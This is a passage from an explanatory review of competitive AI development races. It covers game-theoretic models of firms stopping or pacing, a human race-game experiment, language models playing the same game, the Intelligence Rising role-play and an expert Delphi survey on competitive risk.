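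The thresholds are very high, though. It may be worth taking a 49% risk that one team's project fails, but hardly a 49% risk of a catastrophe for everybody. Han and colleagues treated personal and collective disasters separately, and the distinction matters a great deal when applying the bands to AI.

### When a firm would rather stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm that stops can see whether its rival follows. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either is still advancing, a disaster may strike at some rate, called the hazard, and permanently end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

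If a firm continues for a moment longer, it raises all its future profits by some proportion but also exposes them to the hazard. It should stop when the rate of proportional gain no longer exceeds the hazard rate.

This rule allows a lot of danger. Suppose another year of development would double a company's profits, which is a continuous growth rate of about 0.69 a year. Under the rule, the company should continue until the hazard rate is also 0.69 a year, which is a 50% chance of disaster within the year. Its expected profits are then unchanged, because it is equally likely to double them or lose everything. The rule counts only the company's own losses, so even a firm with no rivals could continue development much further than the public would want.

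If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is an upper limit to how far competition can push the technology. Eventually the hazard is high enough that a firm would stop even if its rival's technology stood still. At that point a firm can safely stop first, because its rival will see this and stop too. No equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing only its own) goes beyond this limit. There is also a lower limit, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started.

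The distance between the floor and the ceiling depends on how much firms' relative position matters. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms divide a market according to who has the better technology. With a typical set of their numbers, the floor is about 1.9 units of development time and the ceiling about 3.5. In another example, better technology only lowers each firm's production costs, and the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59. So competition adds a great deal to the danger only when the leader takes most of the market.

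To study slow news and distrust, the authors use a case in which the two firms have already reached the point where they would like to stop. Each firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrink at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The hazard is 1, and the firms discount the future at 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, a hazard of 1 means a 63% chance of disaster in the first year. A firm's prospects, as multiples of its current annual profit, are:

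| Outcome | Calculation | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 1 / 0.1 | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1 / (0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 1 / (0.1 + 1 + 0.25) | 0.74 |

(These numbers break a condition stated in the paper, that the discount rate should exceed 0.5 − 0.25. The hazard is high enough to keep all the values finite, so the comparisons still work.)

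The hazard of 1 exceeds the growth rate of 0.5, so each firm would stop immediately if it were sure the other would, which makes this a coordination game. A hazard between 0.25 and 0.5 would make it a prisoner's dilemma. When both firms advance together, each firm's profits grow at only 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so both would gain by stopping together at any hazard above 0.25. But if only one firm stopped, the other would continue, because its profits would grow at 0.5, which is more than the hazard. Below 0.25, both firms do better by racing than by stopping together.

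### Slow news

Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped first falls behind and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster.

In the worked example, the firms can race endlessly only if the average delay is longer than 15 years. This threshold is surprisingly high, since with a 15-year delay the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. Being rescued is worth so much to the firms that even this small chance is enough to prevent endless racing. With longer delays, the firms could still stop together at the outset.

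When news travels faster, the race ends in every equilibrium, but each firm would prefer to stop second, because it makes a little extra progress before it learns that the other has stopped. Economists call this a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh find that the average overshoot falls roughly in line with the detection delay, because faster detection reduces the gain from holding out, while each moment of joint delay harms both firms about as much as before.

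### Distrust

So far each firm has known that the other is rational. Suppose instead that a rival might be what game theorists call a "crazy type", which never stops. Each firm can then hold back in two ways. It can stop at the same moment as its rival, without waiting to see whether the rival really does, or it can stop first and hope that the news persuades its rival to stop too.

When two firms are meant to stop together, each is tempted to cheat by continuing until it sees proof that its rival has stopped. If the rival never stops, the firm that waits for proof gets 1.18 instead of 0.74. If the rival does stop, the waiting firm gets less than the full 10, because the danger continues until the proof arrives. The sooner it arrives, the smaller this loss and the stronger the temptation to cheat.

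Faster news has the opposite effect on stopping first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. Trust in the table is the odds that a rival is rational, so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance.

| Average delay | Value of waiting for proof, if the rival stops | Odds needed to stop together | Value of stopping first, if the rival is rational | Odds needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.07 | 2.2 | 0.43 |
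| 1 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 4.7 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.23 | 6.3 | 0.09 |

Fudenberg and Koh divide trust, expressed as odds, into three zones. When the average delay is 4 and the odds are below 0.07, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 0.07 and 0.43, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects. Above 0.43, a firm would be willing to stop first, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The probability of an endless race between them is at most the square of 0.43 divided by the odds. At odds of 1, that limit is 19%, and cutting the delay to 0.5 reduces it to under 1%.

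For firms with very little trust, shortening the delay does not steadily improve safety. At odds of 0.09, or about an 8% chance that the rival is rational, the firms can still stop together if the average delay is 4. Once the delay falls below about 2.3, each firm loses so little by waiting for proof that neither will stop first, and they race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56. Even at a delay of 0.5, the firms have barely entered the high-trust zone, and two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 90%.

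This result is intriguing but narrow. With these numbers, more transparency initially hurts only if each firm thinks there is roughly a 7 to 12% chance that the other is rational. If the hazard is lowered to 0.6, the same formulas give a range of about 34 to 42%, which is easier to imagine. The range rises because a firm has less to lose by continuing a less dangerous race, so it needs more trust in the other firm before it will stop.

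Monitoring should be fast. A modest improvement in a slow system could help rivals wait for each other, whereas a firm that expects an almost immediate response can risk going first. Even instant detection doesn't help if the odds are below about 0.05.

### Pacing instead of stopping

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) responded later that month in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with a model in which firms can slow down, pause and start again whenever they like, which is less drastic than stopping for good.

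Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or behind the safety threshold. Once that firm passes the threshold, both firms are in danger until safety catches up, even if they pause. Pacing means advancing with the threshold at speed g.

Profits depend on capability as before, with a growth rate α of 0.5 from a firm's own progress and a loss rate β of 0.25 from its rival's. Let g be 0.4. Then the choice for two firms level with each other and with safety is:

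- If both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β = 0.25, with a risk of disaster.
- If both pace, profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, without any risk.

Racing adds 0.15 to growth, so the pair does better by pacing if the hazard of racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.15. Since the real hazard may rise as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth as much to the firms as it is under the real hazard.

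This comparison shows what would be good for the two firms, but they may not do it, because each can change only its own speed. The model has two cutoffs for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends on the current state of the race. Pacing can last if the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), which is again 0.15. Racing can also last if the effective hazard is no more than (1 − g)α, which is 0.30.

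| Effective hazard | Better for a tied pair | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Racing | Racing only |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | Pacing | Either one |
| Above 0.30 | Pacing | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

The higher cutoff uses α alone because a firm that slows by itself gives up growth and gets nothing in return from its rival. If the firm is ahead, slowing to the speed of safety removes the danger until its rival draws level. That brief relief is worth the lost growth only if the hazard is above (1 − 0.4) × 0.5 = 0.30. In the middle band, both firms may race because each expects the other to race, even though both would prefer to pace.

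Pacing may also fail because the firms are already too far past the safety threshold. With a constant hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.3 (this model needs one above 0.25), pacing from the threshold is worth 5 and racing is worth 4. But if the firms are tied and safety would need more than about 0.8 units of time to catch up, they do better to keep racing than to wait, still exposed to the hazard, until it does. Companies may therefore not slow down once the danger becomes obvious, because by then safety may be so far behind that profit no longer gives them a reason to wait.

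Faster safety research helps in this model. Raising g from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.15 and 0.30 to 0.05 and 0.10, because the firms give up less by pacing. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance from safety, because most of the danger then comes later. The threat of a race helps as well, since the firms can agree to pace as long as both do and to race forever if either stops pacing. In the middle band this threat is credible, because racing is a firm's best response to a rival that races.

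### Hidden progress

The threat works only if someone notices the breach. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how capable those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and is hidden from the rival.

A firm can now race in secret for a period L before its rival finds out, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival may then race too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same top speed. If L is long enough, the lead is worth more than continued pacing.

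With the values above and a constant hazard of 0.2, pacing survives if the lag is no longer than about 1.8 units of time. At a hazard of 0.16, just above the point where pacing becomes worthwhile, the limit is about 0.3. It rises to 4.6 at a hazard of 0.25, and from 0.30 upwards pacing can survive any lag. Below 0.15, pacing can't survive however open the firms are.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, transparency always helps, because it shortens the period in which a firm can cheat. In *Racing to Ruin* it could do harm, because a distrustful firm was waiting for proof that its rival had stopped. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no crazy types, so firms lack that reason to wait. It suggests that companies could benefit from letting an outside body, such as the evaluation organisation METR, track their internal research. Together, the models make a good case for revealing internal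 progress quickly, as long as companies have some confidence that their rivals are willing to slow down.

### A market that rewards safety

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, instead treats safety as something that saves businesses money. In Tsoy's model, one company provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

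Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. Under Tsoy's formulas, safety is about 2.3 times as valuable to one agency as to the industry when five agencies sell services with a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

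The provider has weaker incentives and may invest too little, because its safety training helps every agency but it collects only part of the benefit through its fees. Strong competition can also reduce the agencies' total investment by cutting into the profits that pay for it. A legal minimum standard raises safety in this model, though a very strict one may make firms give up on the technology or drive the provider out.

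This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks competition always makes products less safe. It is a weaker reply to the race models, because Tsoy considers toxicity, bad advice and misuse but explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The accidents hurt the paying customer, a kind of harm markets already handle fairly well. The main model also has only one provider, so there is no race to build the next system.

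### How well the assumptions hold

The real frontier has more than two developers. If every stop is immediately visible, the extra developers make little difference, because one firm's stop leads to the next and the argument for the ceiling still holds. Distrust, however, becomes a bigger problem as the number of developers grows. If a developer has four rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to be willing to stop, independently of the others, the chance that all four are willing is only 66%.

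*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. This depends largely on how much racing improves a country's chance of winning. When technological uncertainty is high, luck largely decides who wins, so there is less reason to take risks for a lead. The authors assume that racing lowers a country's safety from 1 to 0.85. By their formula, racing against an equal that has paused then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to only 54% if uncertainty is high (a value of 1), but to 73% if it is low (0.15).

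The most important assumption in *Racing to Ruin* may be that both firms know exactly how dangerous the technology is. If they disagreed, one unworried firm could keep both racing, as in the simpler games. That firm would be acting rationally, but to the worried firm it would seem little different from an irrational one. Trust between developers may therefore depend less on good character than on whether they agree about the danger. Shared evidence of risk might encourage restraint as much as better monitoring would, though evidence that reassured everyone would speed up the race.

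The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a dangerous technology remains dangerous after everyone has stopped building it. A firm then stops only if its profit growth is no more than the hazard's rate of increase divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. With a hazard of 1 that is rising by 0.4 a year and a discount rate of 0.1, the threshold is 0.4 / 1.1 = 0.36. A firm with profit growth of 0.5 therefore continues at a level of danger that would have stopped it if the danger ended with development. If the hazard is severe but no longer rising, the firm never stops, because it has little left to lose.

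Stopping is also much easier to recognise in the models than in real life. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm may learn late that its rival has stopped, but the news is always correct and the stop is permanent. A real company could halt a large training run and continue with smaller experiments that matter just as much, such as OpenAI's RLSlow. It could also resume later. According to the paper, the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume, because threats to start again might support an earlier stop or keep a race going beyond the ceiling.

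The firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models care only about profit. If their executives also care about the harm to everyone else, restraint is easier than the cutoffs suggest. Hatred or fear of a rival makes restraint harder. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that under standard investment theory, a firm should delay when a costly mistake can't be undone, but that rivals who see coming second as infinitely bad will strip out safeguards to go faster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also assumes that development costs nothing, whereas a real company that slowed down would save whatever money it had not already committed.

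The formulas are also based on the assumption that people work out their best strategy and follow it. Researchers have begun to test this by putting volunteers into simplified races, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

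## Experiments in which people and AI models play a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes an experiment in which pairs of strangers raced each other. The experiment turned a version of the evolutionary models, which Han had helped to build, into a game. The researchers recruited volunteers through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In the game, each volunteer ran a company that competed with one other for technological supremacy. Winning the race was worth only about £2 in real money.

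### How the race works

In each round both players choose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moves it 1.5. A player also earns a small amount each round, in units worth 2p:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race has a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knows which round will be the last. When it ends, the player who has gone further wins 100 units, or each player gets 50 if they are tied.

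A winner who played Unsafe risks a setback, which wipes out all their earnings from the race, including the prize, but does not affect the loser. If the winner played Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. If they played Unsafe in half the rounds, the chance is half as high. Tied players each face their own risk.

Suppose A and B race under the 60% ceiling and the game ends after five rounds:

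| Round | A plays | B plays | A earns | B earns | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 6.5 | 6 |

A earned 8.4 units in the rounds and won the 100-unit prize, for a total of 108.4. Because A played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, the chance of a setback is 3/5 × 60% = 36%, so A's average payoff is 0.64 × 108.4 = 69.4 units. B lost the race and keeps 6.6 units for certain.

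Round 4 decided the outcome. If A had played Safe in that round, the two would have tied, each with 57 units and a 24% chance of losing them, for an average of 43.3 units each. Compared with that tie, A's extra half step gained A about 26 units and lost B almost 37.

The ceiling determines what kind of game this is. If each player had to choose Safe or Unsafe once for the whole race, they could expect these totals from a race of nine rounds, the average length:

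| Ceiling | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Under the 10% ceiling, two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe. Under the other two ceilings, the players face a coordination game, because each does best by matching the other's choice. The game would be a prisoner's dilemma only with a ceiling between about 13% and 51%, and the experiment included none in that range.

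Players can change their choice each round, though, which makes playing Unsafe tempting again. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carries a setback risk of 6.7% under the 60% ceiling and 10% under the 90% ceiling. It makes the race worth about 103 and 99 units respectively, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

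### What the volunteers did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, recording them before collecting any data so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They predicted that people would play Unsafe less often under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, but the average player chose Unsafe about 56% of the time under both. One reason may be that getting half a step ahead adds little risk under the 60% ceiling and only slightly more under the 90% one.

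They also expected people's taste for risk to affect how they raced. Before the race, each volunteer picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how often someone played Unsafe.

The researchers added the 10% version afterwards, because many volunteers had opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival's moves, which the original model had not predicted. People chose Unsafe 64% of the time in this version, but the lower risk may not be the reason, because the three versions ran at different times and attracted different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players under the 10% ceiling, 43% under the 90% ceiling and 23% under the 60% ceiling. When the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex, risk preference and the influence of paired players on each other, the difference in how often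 people chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant.

The results that give the paper its title are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the predictions had failed. Anyone who searches a dataset for patterns will find some by chance, so these results need to be replicated.

The clearest one concerns the rival's last move. In the full statistical model, when a player had just played Safe and the race was about level, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. That would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. The evidence is weaker in the regression that the researchers preregistered to test risk preferences, which allows the general tendency to play Unsafe to differ between pairs. There the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical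 significance.

After every round, the volunteers saw the other player's move, earnings, risk and progress, which is better information than any developer has about its competitors. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time. But the players could not talk or make binding promises, and the researchers did not run a version with hidden moves, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much transparency helps.

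### Whether falling behind makes people take risks

According to the title, falling behind drives unsafe development, but the data on race position are much less clear than the data on the rival's last move. In the full model, the effect of a lead depends on what both players did in the previous round:

| Previous round | Odds of playing Unsafe, for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | 26% lower |
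| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
| Both played Unsafe | 23% higher |

So players who are behind take more risks mainly when both players have just played Safe. After playing Unsafe themselves, leaders are more likely than players who are behind to play Unsafe again. The 26% figure is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the model leaves out the player's first move. In a simpler model with a single effect for position, leaders play Unsafe slightly more often, but that effect isn't significant at the usual level.

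The causes are hard to separate because nobody assigned the positions at random. Players get ahead by playing Unsafe, so a leader is often someone who tends to play Unsafe anyway. Such a player may also provoke Unsafe replies, so the rival's last move may partly reflect the player's own habits. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their estimates are associations, not causal effects.

The competition was also the same in every version of the experiment. Nobody played alone or for a smaller prize, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. The causal claim in the paper's title therefore goes beyond the evidence. A simple way to test it would be to give a randomly chosen player a head start.

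The experiment also leaves out harm to others, which is central to the argument about AI races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for every team, whoever caused it. In the experiment, a setback takes money only from the winner who ran the risk, so a player can avoid it by coming second. A real developer can't escape a rival's disaster that way. Under the 90% ceiling, a player can do better by losing: one who starts with Safe and then copies a rival who always plays Unsafe stays half a step behind and keeps about 17 units, while playing Unsafe throughout is worth only about 7.

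People might be more careful if their mistakes also cost a stranger money, or less careful if most of the cost fell on the stranger. We can't tell which from this experiment.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The title calls them frontier models, but most are small, cheap versions, and Claude Opus 5 is the most capable of the group. Each model played against a copy of itself. The researchers compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people from the original experiment, and sorted the players into four types according to how they opened and how they responded. Most were either cautious or aggressive starters:

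| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1–5 | Cautious starters | Aggressive starters | Other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 39% | 50% | 11% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 78% | 21% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 52% | 33% | 15% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 0% | 77% | 23% |
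| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

The seven models' average, about 51%, is close to the human average, but most of the models are far more careful or far more reckless than the average person.

Each model's play also varies less than people's. In a separate analysis of the first five rounds, the researchers found eleven common patterns of play. People used all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 followed one of two. The difference is less surprising given that the human sample contains 340 different people, while each model is a single player that raced many times. A fairer comparison might be with one person who played the game sixty times.

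Some models responded to the ceiling much more strongly than people did. Gemini-3-Flash played Unsafe in every round under the 10% ceiling and in 54% of rounds under the 90% ceiling. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two players who could agree on a plan would play roughly as Claude Opus 5 did, because racing together is worth slightly more than being careful under the 10% ceiling and much less under the other ceilings. But a model playing against its own copy has a rival that is likely to choose as it does, whereas the volunteers faced strangers.

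The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the two companies. Pham and colleagues used the last moves, the gap, the risk ceiling and the round number to predict people's choices, but their balanced accuracy was only 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

Instructions changed the models' play far more than personality changed people's. The researchers described a company's executive to the model in six ways, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-taking one raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The percentages in the table therefore describe a model with a particular prompt, and the same model could behave very differently with other instructions.

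It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, even when the rules stayed the same. It never played Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so in up to about a third of its moves with other stories. Claude Opus 5 may understand the game much better, but it was not given the same check, which makes its results harder to interpret.

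### More than two companies

The researchers also ran races with three, four and five companies. Only the two OpenAI models took part, and neither became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe moves | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

This is only weak evidence against the models in which extra competitors increase the danger, because adding companies to this game changes several things at once. If every company plays Safe, each earns 1 unit a round when there are two companies, earns nothing when there are four, and loses 0.2 units when there are five. Each company's share of a tied prize falls from 50 units with two companies to 20 with five, and the prompt gets longer. There were also only ten races for each combination of AI model, ceiling and number of companies,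 and no matched races between two companies.

GPT-5-nano did take more risks when it was behind, playing Unsafe in 33% of its moves when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the prompt described an executive who liked risk, the pattern reversed, and companies played Unsafe in 50% of their moves when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that companies which often played Unsafe had got ahead by doing so. The same possibility makes the human data on race position hard to interpret.

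### Intelligence Rising

Unlike the players in these experiments, those in Intelligence Rising, a role-play exercise about the race to advanced AI, can negotiate, spy on each other and break promises. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reviewed 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, that three of them had run between September 2020 and July 2024.

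Most games had between 8 and 12 players. The players came from university courses, student groups, think tanks, training programmes and insurance companies, and four of the groups came from AI companies. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about the risks of AI. About half of the games were in the United Kingdom.

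The players form four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing large technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two actions of any kind and decides how to use its research capacity, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. Research gradually unlocks more capable systems, up to a level that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys a system at that level, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

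Some events recurred in many games:

- Companies told governments how much safety mattered, then neglected it in their own research until near the end.
- Governments and companies stole each other's research. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn.
- The side that was about to lose attacked the leader. In a few games this went as far as nuclear weapons.
- Teams seldom agreed to slow down. When they did, the facilitator could ask each of them in secret whether it was keeping the agreement, and usually at least one was not.

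In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team with the most advanced AI the chance to delay deployment, but no team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many of these players knew about the risks and had spent the game talking about them. Players sometimes paused development earlier, before anyone had built the most advanced systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that this often prevented a catastrophe, but they thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

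We would expect secret breaches of an agreement from Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden progress, but the games are weak evidence for that model because their designers built much of the race into the rules. Teams have their own conditions for victory and can do research in secret. The designers arranged for companies to get ahead of governments that did not act early, so it is unsurprising that the governments in the games were usually too slow. They also made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. A team that delays deployment near the end of a game may have no later turn to benefit from the delay, whereas a real company would still exist the following year.

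The way the researchers collected their observations adds to the problem. The three facilitators had helped design the game, judged the players' moves, and then wrote the paper with a fourth colleague who led their discussions. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied mainly on memory and on reports for some clients. They had also been comparing notes for years, so they did not reach their shared view of what usually happens independently. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The players were mostly young, educated Europeans and North Americans, who are not typical of the people who would make such decisions, and those who played Chinese leaders were often guessing.

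An earlier paper about the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), lists aims that suit it better, such as illuminating plausible futures, identifying critical decision points and highlighting gaps in research. A good game can suggest a possibility nobody had considered, such as a country attacking because its rival's AI is about to succeed, but it can't show how likely that is.

Facilitators could test some of these observations by changing one rule at a time. For example, they could give a random half of the groups a reliable way to inspect each other's research, and see whether those groups kept more of their agreements. Someone who did not know which groups had inspections would need to judge the results.

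## What experts and developers say about competitive pressure

The volunteers who raced each other for £2 were not AI developers, and most players of Intelligence Rising had never run an AI company. Researchers and journalists have also asked people who study AI risk, people who build AI systems and the people in charge of them what effect competition has. Their answers are hard to weigh because it is easy to say that one would slow down if everybody else did.

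### The Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see how the others answered and why, and can revise their own answers. Responses are anonymous, which makes it harder for well-known experts to sway the others. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

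For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. For example, an expert might give 5 points to negligible harm (level 1), 10 to minor, 30 to substantial, 40 to severe and 15 to catastrophic (level 5). The average level is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.5, halfway between substantial harm (such as up to 99 deaths) and severe harm (such as up to a million deaths).

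One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics". The researchers defined it as developers or states rapidly building and using AI to gain a strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". It came out among the five most severe:

| Risk | Mean severity, 1–5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same, with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
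| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order of the five means very little, because their severity scores differ by at most 0.05 and the 95% interval for a catastrophe from competitive dynamics, 12.0% to 21.6%, overlaps all the others.

The 16.6% figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. One panellist pointed out that a million software engineers losing a $100,000 salary for a year would reach the financial threshold, even if AI left society better off overall. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could together lose that much by wasting half of one quarter's capital spending.

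The definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use the study as evidence that racing is dangerous, because it includes the claim that competition makes unsafe releases more likely. An expert who thought competition harmless could have put all 100 points on negligible harm, but one who thought competition makes AI safer had no way to record that view. The ratings are much better evidence of how harmful experts expect a careless race to be than of whether competition makes developers careless.

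### What might be done, and by whom

The last column of the table gives the panel's estimates if companies and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. With those efforts, the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls by well over half, but the chance from dangerous capabilities, weapons or power centralisation falls by only about two fifths. So the panel seems to have thought the race was easier to fix than the other severe risks.

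Saeri and colleagues warn that a risk with a higher starting figure can fall further. That can't fully explain the results, because competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell by about the same ten percentage points. But the researchers deliberately did not specify the mitigations, so some experts may have imagined a treaty and others a better reporting form.

The experts also scored seven groups on how vulnerable they were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Across nearly all 24 risks, developers of general-purpose AI had a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public who are affected by AI without necessarily using it scored 2 or 3 for responsibility and 4 or 5 for vulnerability. This fits the third premise of the argument about racing, that much of the harm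 falls on people who don't make the decisions.

A high responsibility score is ambiguous, however, because the researchers asked for a single number covering who ought to act, who is able to act and whose actions cause the harm. A government and a developer might both score 5, the government because it has a duty to protect people and the developer because it built the system.

The panellists' written comments show a sharper disagreement about who could calm the race. One expected companies to release products that they privately thought dangerous, as car and chemical makers had done. Another thought there were "very easy things" the industry could do, such as jointly owning an insurance company that set minimum standards and policed its members. This panellist reasoned that no developer would want an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but was less sure that anything similar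 would work between countries. A third wrote that only governments and regulators could efficiently defuse the race.

A mutual insurer might be enough if the developers are in a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would also need heavy penalties, and members would need a reason to stay.

### Who was on the panel

Of the 227 panellists whose type of employer the study lists, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies. Nearly four fifths came from Europe or North America. The researchers know how many people they invited for two of their four recruitment channels. Of those 826 people, 163 took part. Others volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to take part in a survey about its risks, as the researchers acknowledge.

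Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed to know about it, and 68 claimed to know about competitive dynamics. All the experts were also asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, and competitive dynamics did not make the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%. The specialists may overrate their own subject, or the others may have chosen harms that they think competition causes. One panellist who listed competitive dynamics as a top concern described it as upstream of many other risks.

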